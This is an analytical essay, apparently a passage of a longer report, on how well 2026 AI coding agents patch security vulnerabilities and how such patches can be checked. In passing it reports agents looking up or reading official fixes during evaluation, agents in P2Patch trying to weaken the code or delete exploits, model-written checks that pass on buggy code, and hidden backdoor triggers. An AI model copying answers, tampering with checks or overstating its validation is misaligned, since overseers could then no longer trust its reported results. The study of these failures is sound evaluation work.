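Studies from 2026 report success rates from 26% to 84% for some of the strongest agents then available. Most of that variation comes from which flaws the researchers chose, what they told the agent and what they counted as a fix, and little comes from differences between models. GPT-5.5, for example, fixed 81% of the vulnerabilities in one benchmark but succeeded in half of its runs in another. In a third study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 together produced clean fixes 26% of the time.

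### From 23% to 84% on the same vulnerabilities

The 84% comes from the corrected version of PatchEval. The original version, described in *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has 1,000 vulnerabilities made public between 2015 and 2025 in projects written in Go, JavaScript and Python. Earlier benchmarks with runnable tests mostly covered C, C++ and Java. The language affects the kind of flaw. C programs tend to have memory errors, while programs in PatchEval's languages more often have flaws such as faulty login checks or pages that run an attacker's script.

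For 230 of the vulnerabilities, Wei and colleagues built a *container*, an isolated copy of the project with everything needed to run it. They used it to run security and functional tests. They also tried having a language model judge the patches, but it often missed errors and wrongly accepted patches that only looked like the developers' fix.

In one version of the benchmark's task, the model gets the vulnerable functions and only has to write the repair. In the other, it must first find the flaw in the project. Wei and colleagues tested ten models and three agents. The best of them repaired 53 of the 230 vulnerabilities (23.0%), so no agent exceeded that, even with tools. In total, 98 of the vulnerabilities were repaired by at least one model, but only five were repaired by every model. Most of the successful repairs needed only a simple patch.

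The corrected version from July 2026, PatchEval-Verified, uses the same 230 vulnerabilities. Its public repository, maintained by the Chinese technology company ByteDance, lists these results in the README, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities*:

| Agent program | Model | Fixed (of 230) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 193 | 83.9% |
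| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 187 | 81.3% |
| Codex | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 185 | 80.4% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 181 | 78.7% |
| Trae | Seed 2.1 Turbo | 166 | 72.2% |
| OpenCode | Kimi 2.7 Code | 157 | 68.3% |
| OpenCode | GLM 5.2 | 154 | 67.0% |
| Codex | MiniMax-M3 | 152 | 66.1% |
| OpenCode | Qwen3.7 Plus | 144 | 62.6% |

Even the last system in the table fixed almost three times as many vulnerabilities as the best one in 2025. Both the models and the tests had changed, and the README gives no score for a 2025 model on the new tests, so nobody can say exactly how much each change contributed. Correcting overly strict tests in CVE-Bench raised scores by only 3 to 7 percentage points. If PatchEval's old tests were similarly strict, better models and agents account for most of the rise.

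Each figure counts only first attempts, and the top two systems are just six vulnerabilities apart, so their order could easily be due to chance.

The 84% may also somewhat overstate the agents' ability. The agents received the published description of each vulnerability, which can explain much of the mistake. All the vulnerabilities date from 2025 or earlier, so the models may have seen the fixes in training.

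Agents might also be able to copy a repair, because each container holds a patch based on the official fix, in the same folder as the script that checks the agent's work. The prompt leaves out reference information, and according to the README it should not be used as a source for repairs. But the README doesn't specify whether the software that runs the agents hides the patch or the script from them. Le and colleagues caught an agent reading an official patch from a similar folder in their own experiments. Copying wouldn't always work here, though, because some of the official fixes may fail the new tests, according to the README.

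### Six hard vulnerabilities

The 26% figure comes from Off-by-1 Labs, a new research group at the password manager company 1Password. In the group's first paper, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (August 2026), Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six vulnerabilities. The acronym stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects".

All six had become public between 26 March and 12 May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. The researchers wanted difficult cases. They required that the official fix touch several files, functions or paths through the code, and that the changes be more than trivial. The six were:

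- "Copy Fail", which let an ordinary user of a Linux machine gain higher privileges.
- A flaw in Chrome's file-access feature on macOS, which could let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox.
- A flaw in the mail server Exim that let strangers run code on it.
- A flaw in Spring AI, a Java framework for building AI applications, with the same consequence.
- A flaw in the message broker Apache ActiveMQ that let a logged-in user run code.
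- A flaw in Google's coding agent Gemini CLI that let an attacker run code through prompt injection.

Each model worked in three modes, which the paper calls one-shot patching, validator-assisted iteration and free-form exploration. For each vulnerability, the researchers wrote nine prompts that differed in style, instructions and accuracy. Some contained wrong information about the cause or the fix. They ran every combination of mode and prompt 20 times, or 540 attempts per vulnerability for each model and 6,480 in all. They excluded 400 attempts in which the agent seemed to have looked for the official patch.

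1Password's blog post about the study, *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), gives the share of the remaining 6,080 patches in each group. TechRadar breaks down the failures.

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Flaw removed, behaviour preserved | 26.0% |
| Flaw removed, behaviour wrongly changed | 20.1% |
| Flaw not removed | 49.3% |
| Flaw removed, new vulnerability added | 2.3% |
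| Flaw not removed, new vulnerability added | 2.2% |

Apart from rounding, the last three rows add up to the 53.9% that 1Password reports as unresolved or newly vulnerable. In the second row, some patches rejected valid input as well as malicious input. Others changed how the program read expressions, or replaced a list of permitted values with a list of forbidden ones.

Spring AI provides a good example of a fragile patch. The application passed user input to an evaluator for a small programming language, which could run dangerous code. A correct fix replaces this evaluator with a restricted one. Both models often kept the original evaluator and neutralised selected characters in the input. This may block the malicious text in the PoC but let other malicious text through, much like the first `read_report` patch.

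Patches like this didn't necessarily count as failures. 1Password reports that more than a third of the patches in the first two rows similarly blocked a route to the dangerous operation without making the operation safe. A stricter definition of a fix might therefore have produced a figure well below 26%.

The 26.0% is an average over all three modes, so it isn't the result for a single prompt or for an agent working freely. 1Password's post doesn't report the one-shot mode separately. That mode also differs somewhat from the single prompts in the Java and Python studies above, because the researchers required that the models have access to the whole project and its documentation.

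Cost was not a serious obstacle. An attempt, including validation, cost an average of $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. If each model succeeded 26% of the time, a clean fix would cost roughly $8 to $11, excluding the work of identifying which patches are clean.

The models made over a thousand attempts per vulnerability, so the study measures performance on these six flaws fairly precisely. It is a much weaker guide to other flaws, because the success rate varied considerably between vulnerabilities. Each one counts for about a sixth of the average, so replacing one that the models never fixed with one that they fixed 80% of the time would raise the average by about 13 percentage points.

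### Wrong instructions and limited tools

The security company Trail of Bits published a critical review in September 2026. According to Wheeler's summary, some of 1Password's prompts told the agent to apply the wrong fix, some prohibited testing, and the models ran only at their default reasoning effort. The default was medium for GPT-5.5 and high for Opus 4.8.

An agent that obeys a wrong instruction will usually produce a wrong patch, which mostly reflects how it handles bad advice rather than how well it can repair code. In 1Password's revised post, 31% of patches were clean when the guidance was carefully checked and correct, compared with 15% when it was incorrect. By this rough estimate, wrong advice halved the success rate, but removing all the inaccurate prompts would raise the overall figure only from 26% to 31%.

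That estimate depends on which version of the results is right. The August version gave a rate of 65.0% with correct guidance and 15.2% with wrong guidance, the figures TechRadar reported. If 65% is the better measure of what an agent can do with good information, the prompts explain most of the low average, but if 31% is, they explain little. 1Password's post doesn't explain why the figure changed. The two numbers may be based on different prompts or different definitions of success, and until the difference is explained, they are best quoted together.

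The ban on testing could matter more than the wrong advice. In Vul4Py, Claude Sonnet 4 did far better as an agent that could run tests than when given a single prompt. Developers who use a coding agent would rarely forbid it to test its work. Wheeler doesn't say how many of the prompts banned testing, so the effect on the average is hard to estimate.

Higher reasoning effort might also have helped, though probably not dramatically. In PatchBench, a much larger budget per task helped Codex only slightly. This evidence is indirect, because a larger budget isn't the same as a higher effort setting.

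### Models grading models

Another objection is that the model that wrote a patch also graded it, working from a fresh prompt. The other model graded it too, and the researchers averaged the two results because the models differed systematically in how they judged their own work.

In flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), the security blogger Davi Ottenheimer objects that when models both write and grade patches, any blind spot they share will affect both the patch and its grade. Wei and colleagues had reached a similar view of models as judges a year earlier. Ottenheimer also points out that, deep in its paper, 1Password reports that the automated grades agreed with the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time.

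This rate is low, but less than a third of the headline figure could be wrong. There were five possible grades, and some disagreements may have been between two kinds of failure. The researchers also had people settle cases where the two models disagreed. If they measured agreement mainly on those cases, the rate across all patches would be higher.

Ottenheimer's best evidence comes from Copy Fail. The graders had instructions to treat the official fix as correct, but the kernel maintainers' first fix contained an off-by-one error, which they corrected in the next commit. A patch that repeated the error therefore matched the official fix. According to the paper, 129 of 400 GPT-5.5 patches and 119 of 383 Claude patches repeated it. The graders noticed the error in only 24 of these 248 patches.

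The researchers found the error by comparing the patches with the corrected fix, without using a model as a judge, so the count of 248 is one of the study's more reliable numbers. Counting the other 224 patches as adding a vulnerability would raise the share that did from 4.5% to about 8%, if none of them were already counted for another reason. Even if the graders had scored all 224 as clean, removing them would lower the 26.0% only to about 22%.

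The paper describes a similar problem with Chrome, where between 38.5% and 41.9% of the patches that used the right overall design moved the flaw into a callback (a function that runs later) instead of removing it. The graders accepted many of these patches as clean.

Ottenheimer presents all this as proof that 1Password's report is false, and it does show that the grading was unreliable. But both of these errors made the models look better than they were, while the objections about prompts, testing and effort concern conditions that probably made the models do worse than they could have. Nobody has corrected for all of these problems at once, so it isn't clear whether a better version of the study would give a figure above or below 26%.

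### Compared with whom?

The study has no human baseline, so a reader can't tell whether 26% means that models are bad at these repairs or that the repairs are hard for everybody.

Ottenheimer observes that the paper contains two human repairs that can be checked, and that both went wrong. One was the first kernel fix for Copy Fail. The other was in the web server freenginx, whose maintainers rejected a patch from Trail of Bits and wrote their own. The maintainers' patch let a client crash the server. He concludes that the measured success rate for humans is "zero for two".

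Two cases are too few to establish how often human fixes fail, and a paper about faulty patches is more likely to discuss failures than successes. Still, these cases and PatchEval-Verified's warning about its own reference patches show that an official fix isn't automatically correct. For a fair baseline, several engineers who hadn't seen the flaw would work under a time limit with the same information as the models, and their patches would be checked the same way.

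### Why 86% is an upper bound

The Trail of Bits review also re-examined the patches and, according to Wheeler, found that 2,634 of 3,067 (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the task. This count left out patches that seemed to draw on the official fix.

Every complete repair blocks the supplied exploit, but so do many incomplete ones. So if the exploit test worked properly, at most 2,634 of those 3,067 patches are complete repairs, and the number could be much lower. Wheeler notes that the review itself makes this clear and calls 86% far too generous as a repair rate.

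Combining 1Password's categories shows how much depends on the definition of success:

| What counts as success | Share | Patches examined |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw removed, behaviour preserved, no new vulnerability | 26.0% | 6,080 |
| Flaw removed, no new vulnerability | 46.1% | 6,080 |
| Flaw removed | 48.4% | 6,080 |
| Supplied exploit blocked | 86% | 3,067 |

Ignoring changed behaviour and new vulnerabilities accounts for about 22 of the 60 percentage points between the first and last rows. The rest of the gap may come from patches that blocked the supplied exploit but left other routes open, from mistakes by the graders, and from the last row covering only about half as many patches as the others.

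PatchBench gives a rough idea of how far the 86% might fall under fuller checks. The number of tasks its agents solved was only a little over half the number in which they stopped the PoC. If the same proportion held here, 86% would fall to about 47%. This is only an illustration, because PatchBench covers different flaws and agents, but it suggests that the true success rate for reasonable prompts could be far from both headline figures.

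### Research standards and the October revision

In *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (2026), security researcher Suha Sabi Hussain mainly criticizes the scholarship of 1Password's paper. She points out that it claims there is "very little prior work" on the subject, cites just 19 sources, mostly company blog posts, and doesn't mention Meta's AutoPatchBench. She also lists an arithmetic error, a diagram that lacks the markings its caption describes, and the use of "peer review" for comments from three colleagues in the industry.

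Some of these are small, and none shows that 26% is too high or too low. Hussain offers no figure of her own and argues that a critic doesn't need one to show that a claim is unsupported. She worries more that a company with a big audience can spread weak results further than academics can spread careful ones. She asked 1Password for a correction or retraction.

1Password updated its work on 26 October 2026, and the revised post still gives 26.0% as the main result but is much clearer about where that figure applies. Ottenheimer had complained that the original title left out "complex", and the new title includes "complex" and "novel". 1Password also states several times in the post that the average covers prompts of mixed accuracy. Keith Hoodlet, one of the three original authors, was not involved in the update.

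In reply to its critics, 1Password says it wanted to model constraints that developers plausibly face, including default settings, cost limits and wrong information about a flaw. It accepts that these constraints may have limited what the agents could produce, and proposes to study next whether stronger verification would change the results. It has also released all 6,480 patches, including the 400 it excluded, and the software that graded them.

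This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, since developers do receive wrong diagnoses and it is useful to know that models often follow them. It supports the average less well, because the average depends on how many of the nine prompts were misleading, and no survey shows how often developers receive wrong diagnoses in practice. A team with accurate bug reports and agents that can run tests has little reason to expect 26%.

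The update also changed the study's starting hypothesis. In the original August paper, Mierczuk and colleagues wrote that they had expected the models to fail or add new vulnerabilities more than 30% of the time. The revised October post says the hypothesis was a success rate above 67%, so the same result that had been better than expected in August now fell short of expectations.

### Who benefits from which figure?

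Several parties have a commercial interest in the answer. 1Password, for example, sells security products and used the study to launch its research group, and a striking result helps publicise that group.

Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a joint project with OpenAI in which the company's engineers use models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber to find and fix flaws in open-source software. It reports hundreds of bugs, 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects in the first week. 1Password's paper criticises two of the project's patches in a case study, so Trail of Bits was partly defending its own work when it reviewed the paper.

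According to Hussain, everyone who wrote 1Password's paper came from Trail of Bits, where she also used to work. Ottenheimer is openly hostile to 1Password, accuses it of deliberate disinformation and says he is filing a legal complaint. His accusation goes well beyond the evidence, especially since 1Password published the grading failures he cites.

Some of PatchEval's creators also have a stake in the results, because they work at ByteDance, which makes the Trae agent and the Seed models. Trae with a Seed model came fifth on PatchEval-Verified, behind four Codex entries, so there is no obvious sign that the benchmark favours it.

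None of this settles who is right, but readers can check the most useful points themselves. They can download 1Password's patches and count how many repeat the kernel's off-by-one error, or rerun the supplied exploits.

### The studies side by side

Other studies fall between the two extremes. Team Atlanta says it chose its 63 crashes to cover a range of projects and flaws, not to be especially difficult. The table gives the best result from each study, except for 1Password's, which is an average for two models.

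| Study | Flaws | Information given | Tools | Check | Model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 230 in Go, JavaScript and Python | Vulnerable functions, or the whole project | None for models, various for agents | Security and functional tests | Best of 13 systems from 2025 | 23.0% |
| PatchEval-Verified | The same 230 | Published description | Coding agent | Revised tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% |
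| 1Password | 6 recent, complex flaws | Mixed, sometimes wrong | Three modes, testing sometimes banned | Grades from both models | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 26.0% |
| CVE-Bench | 20 in Python, mostly easier ones | Full advisory, exploit report or location | File editing and tests, 20 turns | Hidden security tests and existing tests | GPT-5.5 | 50% |
| Team Atlanta | 63 in C and Java, written for a competition | Crashing input and crash log | Coding agent, three attempts | Tests, then human review | Best of ten configurations | About 71% |
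| PatchBench | 213 in C and C++, fixed away from the crash | PoC and sanitizer report | Coding agent, no web access | Many crashing and harmless inputs, unit tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% |

PatchEval-Verified and PatchBench offer the clearest comparison because both tested GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The agent succeeded 84% of the time on PatchEval-Verified and 59% on PatchBench. PatchBench has harder flaws and stricter checks, while PatchEval-Verified gives the agent a written description of the flaw. The two also use different programming languages, so the 25-point gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

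GPT-5.5 scored 81% on PatchEval-Verified but 50% on CVE-Bench. Part of that gap comes from the versions of CVE-Bench that withhold information. With the full advisory, which is closest to what PatchEval-Verified provides, GPT-5.5 solved 12 of 20 tasks, or 60%. With so few tasks, the margin of error is about 20 points either way, and the agent often ran out of turns. The two benchmarks may therefore disagree by much less than the 31 points between their headline scores.

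For a developer, the row closest to their own situation is more useful than the average of all six. Someone with a published advisory for a Python or JavaScript library, a good test suite and a current coding agent is closer to PatchEval-Verified. Someone with only a crash in a C program is closer to Team Atlanta's or PatchBench's tasks. For a newly discovered flaw that spans several parts of a large project, 1Password's vulnerabilities are the closest match, though its prompts may not match as well.

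### Newer models

None of these results comes from the newest generation of models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The most recent model in the table is GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1Password's researchers started work in May 2026. Liu and colleagues did test GPT-6 Luna on repair, but without tools. Farrag tested GPT-6.2 Astra as an agent that reviewed short programs for ordinary bugs rather than repairing security flaws.

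Newer models have scored higher wherever researchers kept the test the same. On PatchEval-Verified, Codex fixed 181 vulnerabilities with GPT-5.4, 187 with GPT-5.5 and 193 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Each difference is small enough to be chance, though both are increases. The newest models could fix at most 37 more vulnerabilities on this test, or fewer if any of the remaining tests are faulty.

Stricter tests leave more room for improvement. In PatchBench, when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-5 in OpenHands, the share of proof-of-concept exploits stopped rose by only 2 percentage points, but the share of tasks solved rose by 16. A newer model could therefore be much better at repair yet show almost no gain on a benchmark that only replays the exploit.

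## How can a patch be checked when good tests are missing?

Many projects have few tests or none. Wang and Meng, in *Web Application Vulnerability Repair via Context-Aware Fault Localization and Directed Differential Fuzzing*, looked at 12 PHP web applications that security researchers often study. Seven had no test suite and two had a limited one. Four of the seven are small, with under 15,000 lines, so large projects are probably better tested. But Wang and Meng found that even the existing suites were outdated and incomplete.

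A developer without good tests can still check a patch using the exploit and the old program. The exploit should no longer work, and the patched program should handle most legitimate inputs the same way the old one did.

### A checking procedure

1. Record what the old code does before anyone edits it, using both ordinary and odd inputs. This gives a baseline, which includes any bugs the code already had.
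2. Reproduce the flaw on the old code. This shows that the exploit and the test setup work, so it means something if the exploit later fails.
3. Make the smallest edit that removes the root cause. This proves nothing about the patch, but it leaves fewer changes to check. A prompt in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) tells the model to fix only the vulnerability and not to add features or reorganise the code.
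4. Replay the exploit on the patched code, then vary it by changing the values, the encoding and the route into the program. This shows that those particular attacks fail.
5. Run whatever tests exist. This shows that the behaviour they cover still works.
6. Run the old and new versions on the same benign inputs and compare the results. This shows where the two agree.
7. Fuzz the patched code. This can find failures that nobody thought of, if something such as a sanitizer can recognise them.
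8. Inspect every difference between the versions. This separates intended changes from regressions, and it takes somebody who knows what the program is for.

### The procedure on the file-path function

For `read_report`, the developer can build a test machine with a report at `/srv/reports/2026/q1.txt` and two files outside the base directory, `/srv/secrets.txt` and `/srv/reports_old/q1.txt`. A sanitizer doesn't detect when the function reads the wrong file, so each outside file should contain a unique marker string, which shows a leak if it appears in any result.

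This code runs both versions and prints every difference:

```python
def outcome(read, name):
    try:
        return "data", read("/srv/reports", name)
    except Exception as error:
        return "error", type(error).__name__

for name in names:
    before = outcome(old_read, name)
    after = outcome(new_read, name)
    if before != after:
        print(name, before, after)
```

Random characters would rarely form a useful path, so it is better to build the names from relevant parts. These could be an empty string, `.`, `..`, `srv`, `reports_old`, `2026`, `q1.txt` and `secrets.txt`. Joining one to four of these eight parts with slashes gives 8 + 64 + 512 + 4,096 = 4,680 names, few enough to try them all.

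These names include absolute paths, subdirectories and a neighbouring directory, so they expose every faulty patch from the earlier example.

The correct patch leaks nothing, but it still behaves differently from the old code in several ways:

| Name | Old code | Correct patch | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `../secrets.txt` | leaks | `ValueError` | Intended |
| `../q1.txt` | `FileNotFoundError` | `ValueError` | Check that callers handle the new error |
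| `srv/../2026/q1.txt` | `FileNotFoundError` | returns the report | Unplanned, probably harmless |

The last difference is easy to miss when reading the code. Linux refuses the path because the reports directory contains no directory called `srv`. Python's `realpath` cancels `srv/..` without checking that `srv` exists, so the new version finds the report. The user could read that report anyway, so the change doesn't matter for security.

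### Comparing a patch with the old program

Wang and Meng automated this comparison in SlicePatch, a repair system for PHP applications. It runs the old and patched applications side by side and sends both the same requests, which it makes by varying the exploit. A patch passes if no variant of the attack works, PHP reports no new errors, and benign requests get the same response from both. SlicePatch ignores timestamps and random tokens, and repeats any request that gets different responses in case the difference was a glitch. It tests each patch for an hour.

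Using GPT-5, SlicePatch repaired 91 of 96 vulnerabilities with side-by-side fuzzing and 80 without it. The researchers also reviewed the successful patches by hand.

Across seven models, SlicePatch rejected 7,002 patches. Replaying the exploit caught 64.3% of them, and the side-by-side fuzzing caught the other 35.7%. The patches caught by fuzzing changed normal behaviour (14.9% of all rejections), caused PHP errors (12.3%) or still allowed a variant of the attack (8.5%). A syntax check takes seconds and would have caught many of the PHP errors, so the hour of fuzzing was needed for somewhat less than 35.7% of the rejections.

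The comparison also gave some wrong results. It rejected two correct patches because earlier requests had changed the database of one copy but not the other. Restoring both databases before each request would prevent this but take longer. It also accepted a patch that broke the login page of the photo gallery Piwigo with a syntax error. The fuzzer spent the whole hour trying to log in and found no vulnerability, so the system recorded a success. Wang and Meng now count repeated login failures as a failed patch.

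SlicePatch needs a working exploit and covers only three types of web vulnerability. Sarker and Lahiri applied the same idea to memory errors in C and C++ programs and raised the share of behaviour-changing patches caught from 6% to 64%. The share rose to 79% when a model read the code and proposed inputs on which the patched program might behave differently, though such a model can also report differences that don't exist.

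They suggest testing inputs that come close to triggering the flaw, because patches often get limits wrong. Their faulty OpenSC patch reversed a condition, so it rejected every name it could read. It also had an off-by-one error that excluded the last valid position in the table. An input for that position would reveal the off-by-one error even after somebody corrected the condition.

### Why comparing internal values can reject sound patches

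AutoPatchBench, Meta's benchmark of 136 C and C++ vulnerabilities, compares the patched program with the developers' fixed version rather than with the old program. It first builds the patched program, replays the crash, and fuzzes the program for ten minutes. It then runs both versions in a debugger on inputs from fuzzing. Because the two patches may change different functions, it looks further up the chain of calls for a function that leads to both, and compares arguments, local variables and return values there.

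Some values differ for harmless reasons, so the tool runs each input three times and ignores anything that varies between runs. It also ignores fields with "build" or "time" in their names. If both versions run out of time, it treats them as equivalent, which could hide a real difference.

Meta tested several models on 113 of the easier vulnerabilities, using a simple system that could change only one function. About 60% of the attempts produced a patch that compiled and stopped the crash, but only 5% to 11% also passed the fuzzing and the comparison. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the success rate fell from 61.1% to 5.3%. All of these models are now old.

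Security experts then reviewed 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had passed the fuzzing, and accepted five. The comparison passed all five, but also passed seven that the experts rejected. It correctly failed the other 32. With only five sound patches in the sample, this is weak evidence that the comparison rarely rejects sound patches.

The PatchBench researchers object that correct patches can differ in their intermediate values. Suppose one version of `read_report` replaces `path` with the resolved path, while another puts the resolved path in a new variable. For the name `2026/../summary.txt`, both return the same report, but `path` still contains `..` in the second version. A tool that compared local variables would reject one of the patches.

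AutoPatchBench would not detect this difference because it checks further up the chain of calls. Other harmless differences can reach that level, for example if one patch reserves a larger buffer than the other and the calling function stores the buffer's size. Comparing only the final output, as PatchBench does, avoids these false alarms but can miss damage inside the program that would affect only a later operation.

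### Attacking the patch again

Someone who knows the patch can look for ways around it. In P2Patch, built by Iranmanesh and colleagues, one agent writes an exploit and another writes a patch that blocks it. The first agent then attacks the patched program. If it finds another working exploit for the same vulnerability, the second agent has to block that one too, and this can continue for up to four rounds.

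A separate program determines whether each agent has succeeded by running the exploits and checking that the patch hasn't broken tests that passed before. It also undoes any attempt by the attacking agent to weaken the code being patched, or by the patching agent to delete an exploit.

The researchers scored the final patches with exploits that neither agent had seen. They compared P2Patch with a single pass by an agent using the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5:

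| | Single pass | P2Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden exploits blocked, of those the official fix blocks (101 vulnerabilities) | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Hidden exploits blocked, of those the official fix misses (40 vulnerabilities) | 42.1% | 62.5% |
| Average cost per vulnerability | $0.45 | $2.09 |

Most of the gain came from attacking the patch, not from starting with a working exploit. Two rounds gave most of the benefit against exploits that the official fix misses. For 81 of the 101 vulnerabilities, P2Patch and the single pass scored the same on exploits that the official fix blocks.

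An exploit can also lead the patching agent to make too narrow a repair. In one archive-extraction case, the patching agent fixed only the route that the first exploit used, while the single-pass agent had fixed more. The attacking agent then failed to find the remaining routes. It is therefore safer to give the patching agent a description of the whole flaw as well as the exploit.

A failed attack doesn't show that no exploit exists, and Iranmanesh and colleagues call their result "bounded hardening, not proof". Four runs were still producing new exploits in the fourth round, when they reached the limit.

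### Tests written by the same model

A model that misunderstood the flaw may repeat the misunderstanding if it is asked to write the missing tests. The evidence on this comes mostly from ordinary bugs, not security flaws.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, gave five models short programming tasks and kept only faulty solutions. When a model wrote tests in the same conversation as its faulty code, the tests caught about 14% of the faults. When it wrote them in a new conversation from the task description alone, they caught 25%. Neither longer reasoning before writing the tests nor writing more tests eliminated the difference. Nearly all the test suites ran over 90% of the code, so high coverage did not guarantee that the tests would find the fault.

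Agents often run checks that can't detect the bug. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, give the example of a date function that mishandles regional formats. A test that only checks whether the function returns text passes before and after the repair. They had GPT-5.6 Sol repair 110 ordinary bugs several times each, then reran its passing checks on the original code. Of the 2,548 checks they could compare, 46.0% also passed on the buggy code. In 23.8% of the runs without any feedback, the agent submitted a patch and every comparable passing check also passed on the buggy code.

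The obvious remedy is to run every new security test on the old code, where it should fail. When Xu and Wu automatically told the agent whether its checks also passed on the old code, the 23.8% fell to 13.6%. This feedback gave the agent better evidence about its patches, but the share of bugs it fixed rose only from 65.9% to 66.8%.

A test that fails on the old code can still be wrong. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that it may fail for some reason other than the reported bug. It may also be too specific to the agent's own patch. Of the checks in Xu and Wu's study that failed on the old code and passed on the agent's version, 26.9% rejected the developers' fix.

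Other studies suggest that these problems are common:

- In *REAgent* (2026), only 13% of the tests that a model wrote without extra guidance were correct when compared with the developers' fix. A more elaborate method raised this to between 23% and 46%.
- *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that model-written tests caught at most about 30% of faults in model-written code, even with a specification and inputs that triggered the faults.
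- Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, told four models to write more or fewer tests. The number of problems each model solved changed by at most 13 out of 500.

*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Model-written tests caught 20 of 29 known Python bugs, while the projects' existing tests caught 5. But the model had seen each bug's description and correct patch, while developers had written the existing tests without these bugs in mind. This suggests that models can write useful tests once a trusted fix exists, which doesn't help much when the fix itself needs checking.

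Someone who has to rely on model-written tests should therefore ask for them in a new conversation, giving the model a description of the flaw and of what the function should do, but not the patch.

### Can a proof replace the tests?

A proof can cover every input at once, whereas a test checks only one. A program called a solver can prove that two pieces of code are equivalent. It treats the inputs as unknowns and searches for values that make the two pieces give different results. If it can show that no such values exist, the two pieces always give the same result.

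*SoK*, the survey of repair methods, gives an example from binutils, a set of tools for working with compiled programs. The developers' patch reports an error if `bytes > sizeof(val)`, where `val` takes up 8 bytes. An automatically generated patch reports one if `!(bytes <= 8)`, meaning "not at most 8". The two conditions are equivalent for all 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit number, and a solver can prove this without trying any of them.

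It is harder to decide what to compare the patched program with. The patched program *P′* can't be equivalent to the original *P*, because the patch has to change some behaviour. A useful proof would show that *P′(x)* = *P(x)* for every input *x* outside the set *E* of exploiting inputs. This requires defining *E* exactly, which takes much of the same understanding as writing the patch. Even then, the proof would fail for a good patch that deliberately changes other behaviour, as the OpenSC developers' fix did.

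Proving that a patch is equivalent to a trusted fix is simpler, but a newly discovered flaw has no trusted fix. A human fix may also be wrong, as the first kernel patch for Copy Fail was, and any patch equivalent to it would be wrong too.

Real programs are also much more complicated than a single comparison. To reason about `read_report`, a solver would need a precise description of how the file system handles directories and symbolic links. *Lares* (2025) describes a tool that checks whether a program already contains a particular patch. The tool uses the solver Z3 where it can and asks an LLM about the cases Z3 can't settle, though the LLM's answer may be useful without being a proof.

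### Choosing among several patches

Another option is to get patches from several agents and pick the best. Team Atlanta tried this with the patches from its study of 63 crashes. For each crash, the researchers gave GPT-5.3 Codex, running in Copilot, the patches that had passed the automatic checks and asked it to choose the one most likely to be correct. They told it only that the patches had passed and might still be wrong.

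Group sizes ranged from three to ten candidates. On crashes where at least one candidate was wrong, the chosen patches were correct more often than any single agent's at every group size except seven and eight, where they tied with the best agent. Groups of three gave the best results on average. One trial with eight did better by a single patch, but larger groups brought no reliable gain. Since the cost of generating patches rises in proportion to their number, three seems a sensible choice.

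Team Atlanta suggests that comparing patches helps because one that only guards against the crash may look reasonable by itself, but less so beside one that corrects the cause. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

Selection can't help if every candidate patch is wrong. This may happen often with difficult flaws, since the wrong patches in the study clustered on certain crashes. Being selected also doesn't show that a patch is correct, so it needs the same checks as any other.

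### What can a clean run show?

Suppose the patched program passes on every one of *n* test inputs. If it really fails on a share *p* of inputs, and the test inputs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 10,000 clean inputs, the upper bound is 0.03%, so a service that handles a million requests a day could still fail on 300 of them.

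The bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. If the 10,000 came from a random sample of last month's requests, it applies to similar requests. It doesn't cover a feature that people use only at the end of the year, or inputs chosen by an attacker. It also doesn't apply directly to most fuzzing, because fuzzers create new inputs by altering earlier ones, so the inputs aren't independent.

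Planted code is the hardest case for random testing. Suppose it acts only when the input is one particular 64-bit number, and the attacker knows that number and can trigger the code with a single input. There are 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, such numbers. The chance that 10,000 random ones include the trigger is about 1 in 1.8 million billion, so the tests are almost equally likely to find nothing whether or not the planted code is there. To have a 95% chance of hitting the trigger, a tester would need about 3 × 2⁶⁴ random inputs, which would take around 1.75 million years at a million per second.

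Comparing the old and new versions won't reveal the planted code if both contain it. In the earlier example, the name `2026/q0.txt` made `read_report` return a private key. None of the 4,680 test names matches it. Even if one did, both versions would return the same key, so the comparison would find no difference. Only a separate check for leaked secrets would catch the leak.

A fuzzer can do much better than chance if it takes values from the code itself. SlicePatch's fuzzer collects values from comparisons in the code that the patch changed. A fuzzer that did this for the whole function would soon try `2026/q0.txt`. But an attacker can store only a cryptographic hash of the trigger, a value that is easy to compute from the trigger but impractical to reverse. The trigger then appears nowhere in the code, so running the program is very unlikely to reveal it. Someone reading the code could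 still notice the odd comparison and ask why a function that reads reports needs it.

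## Do human reviewers catch what the tests miss?

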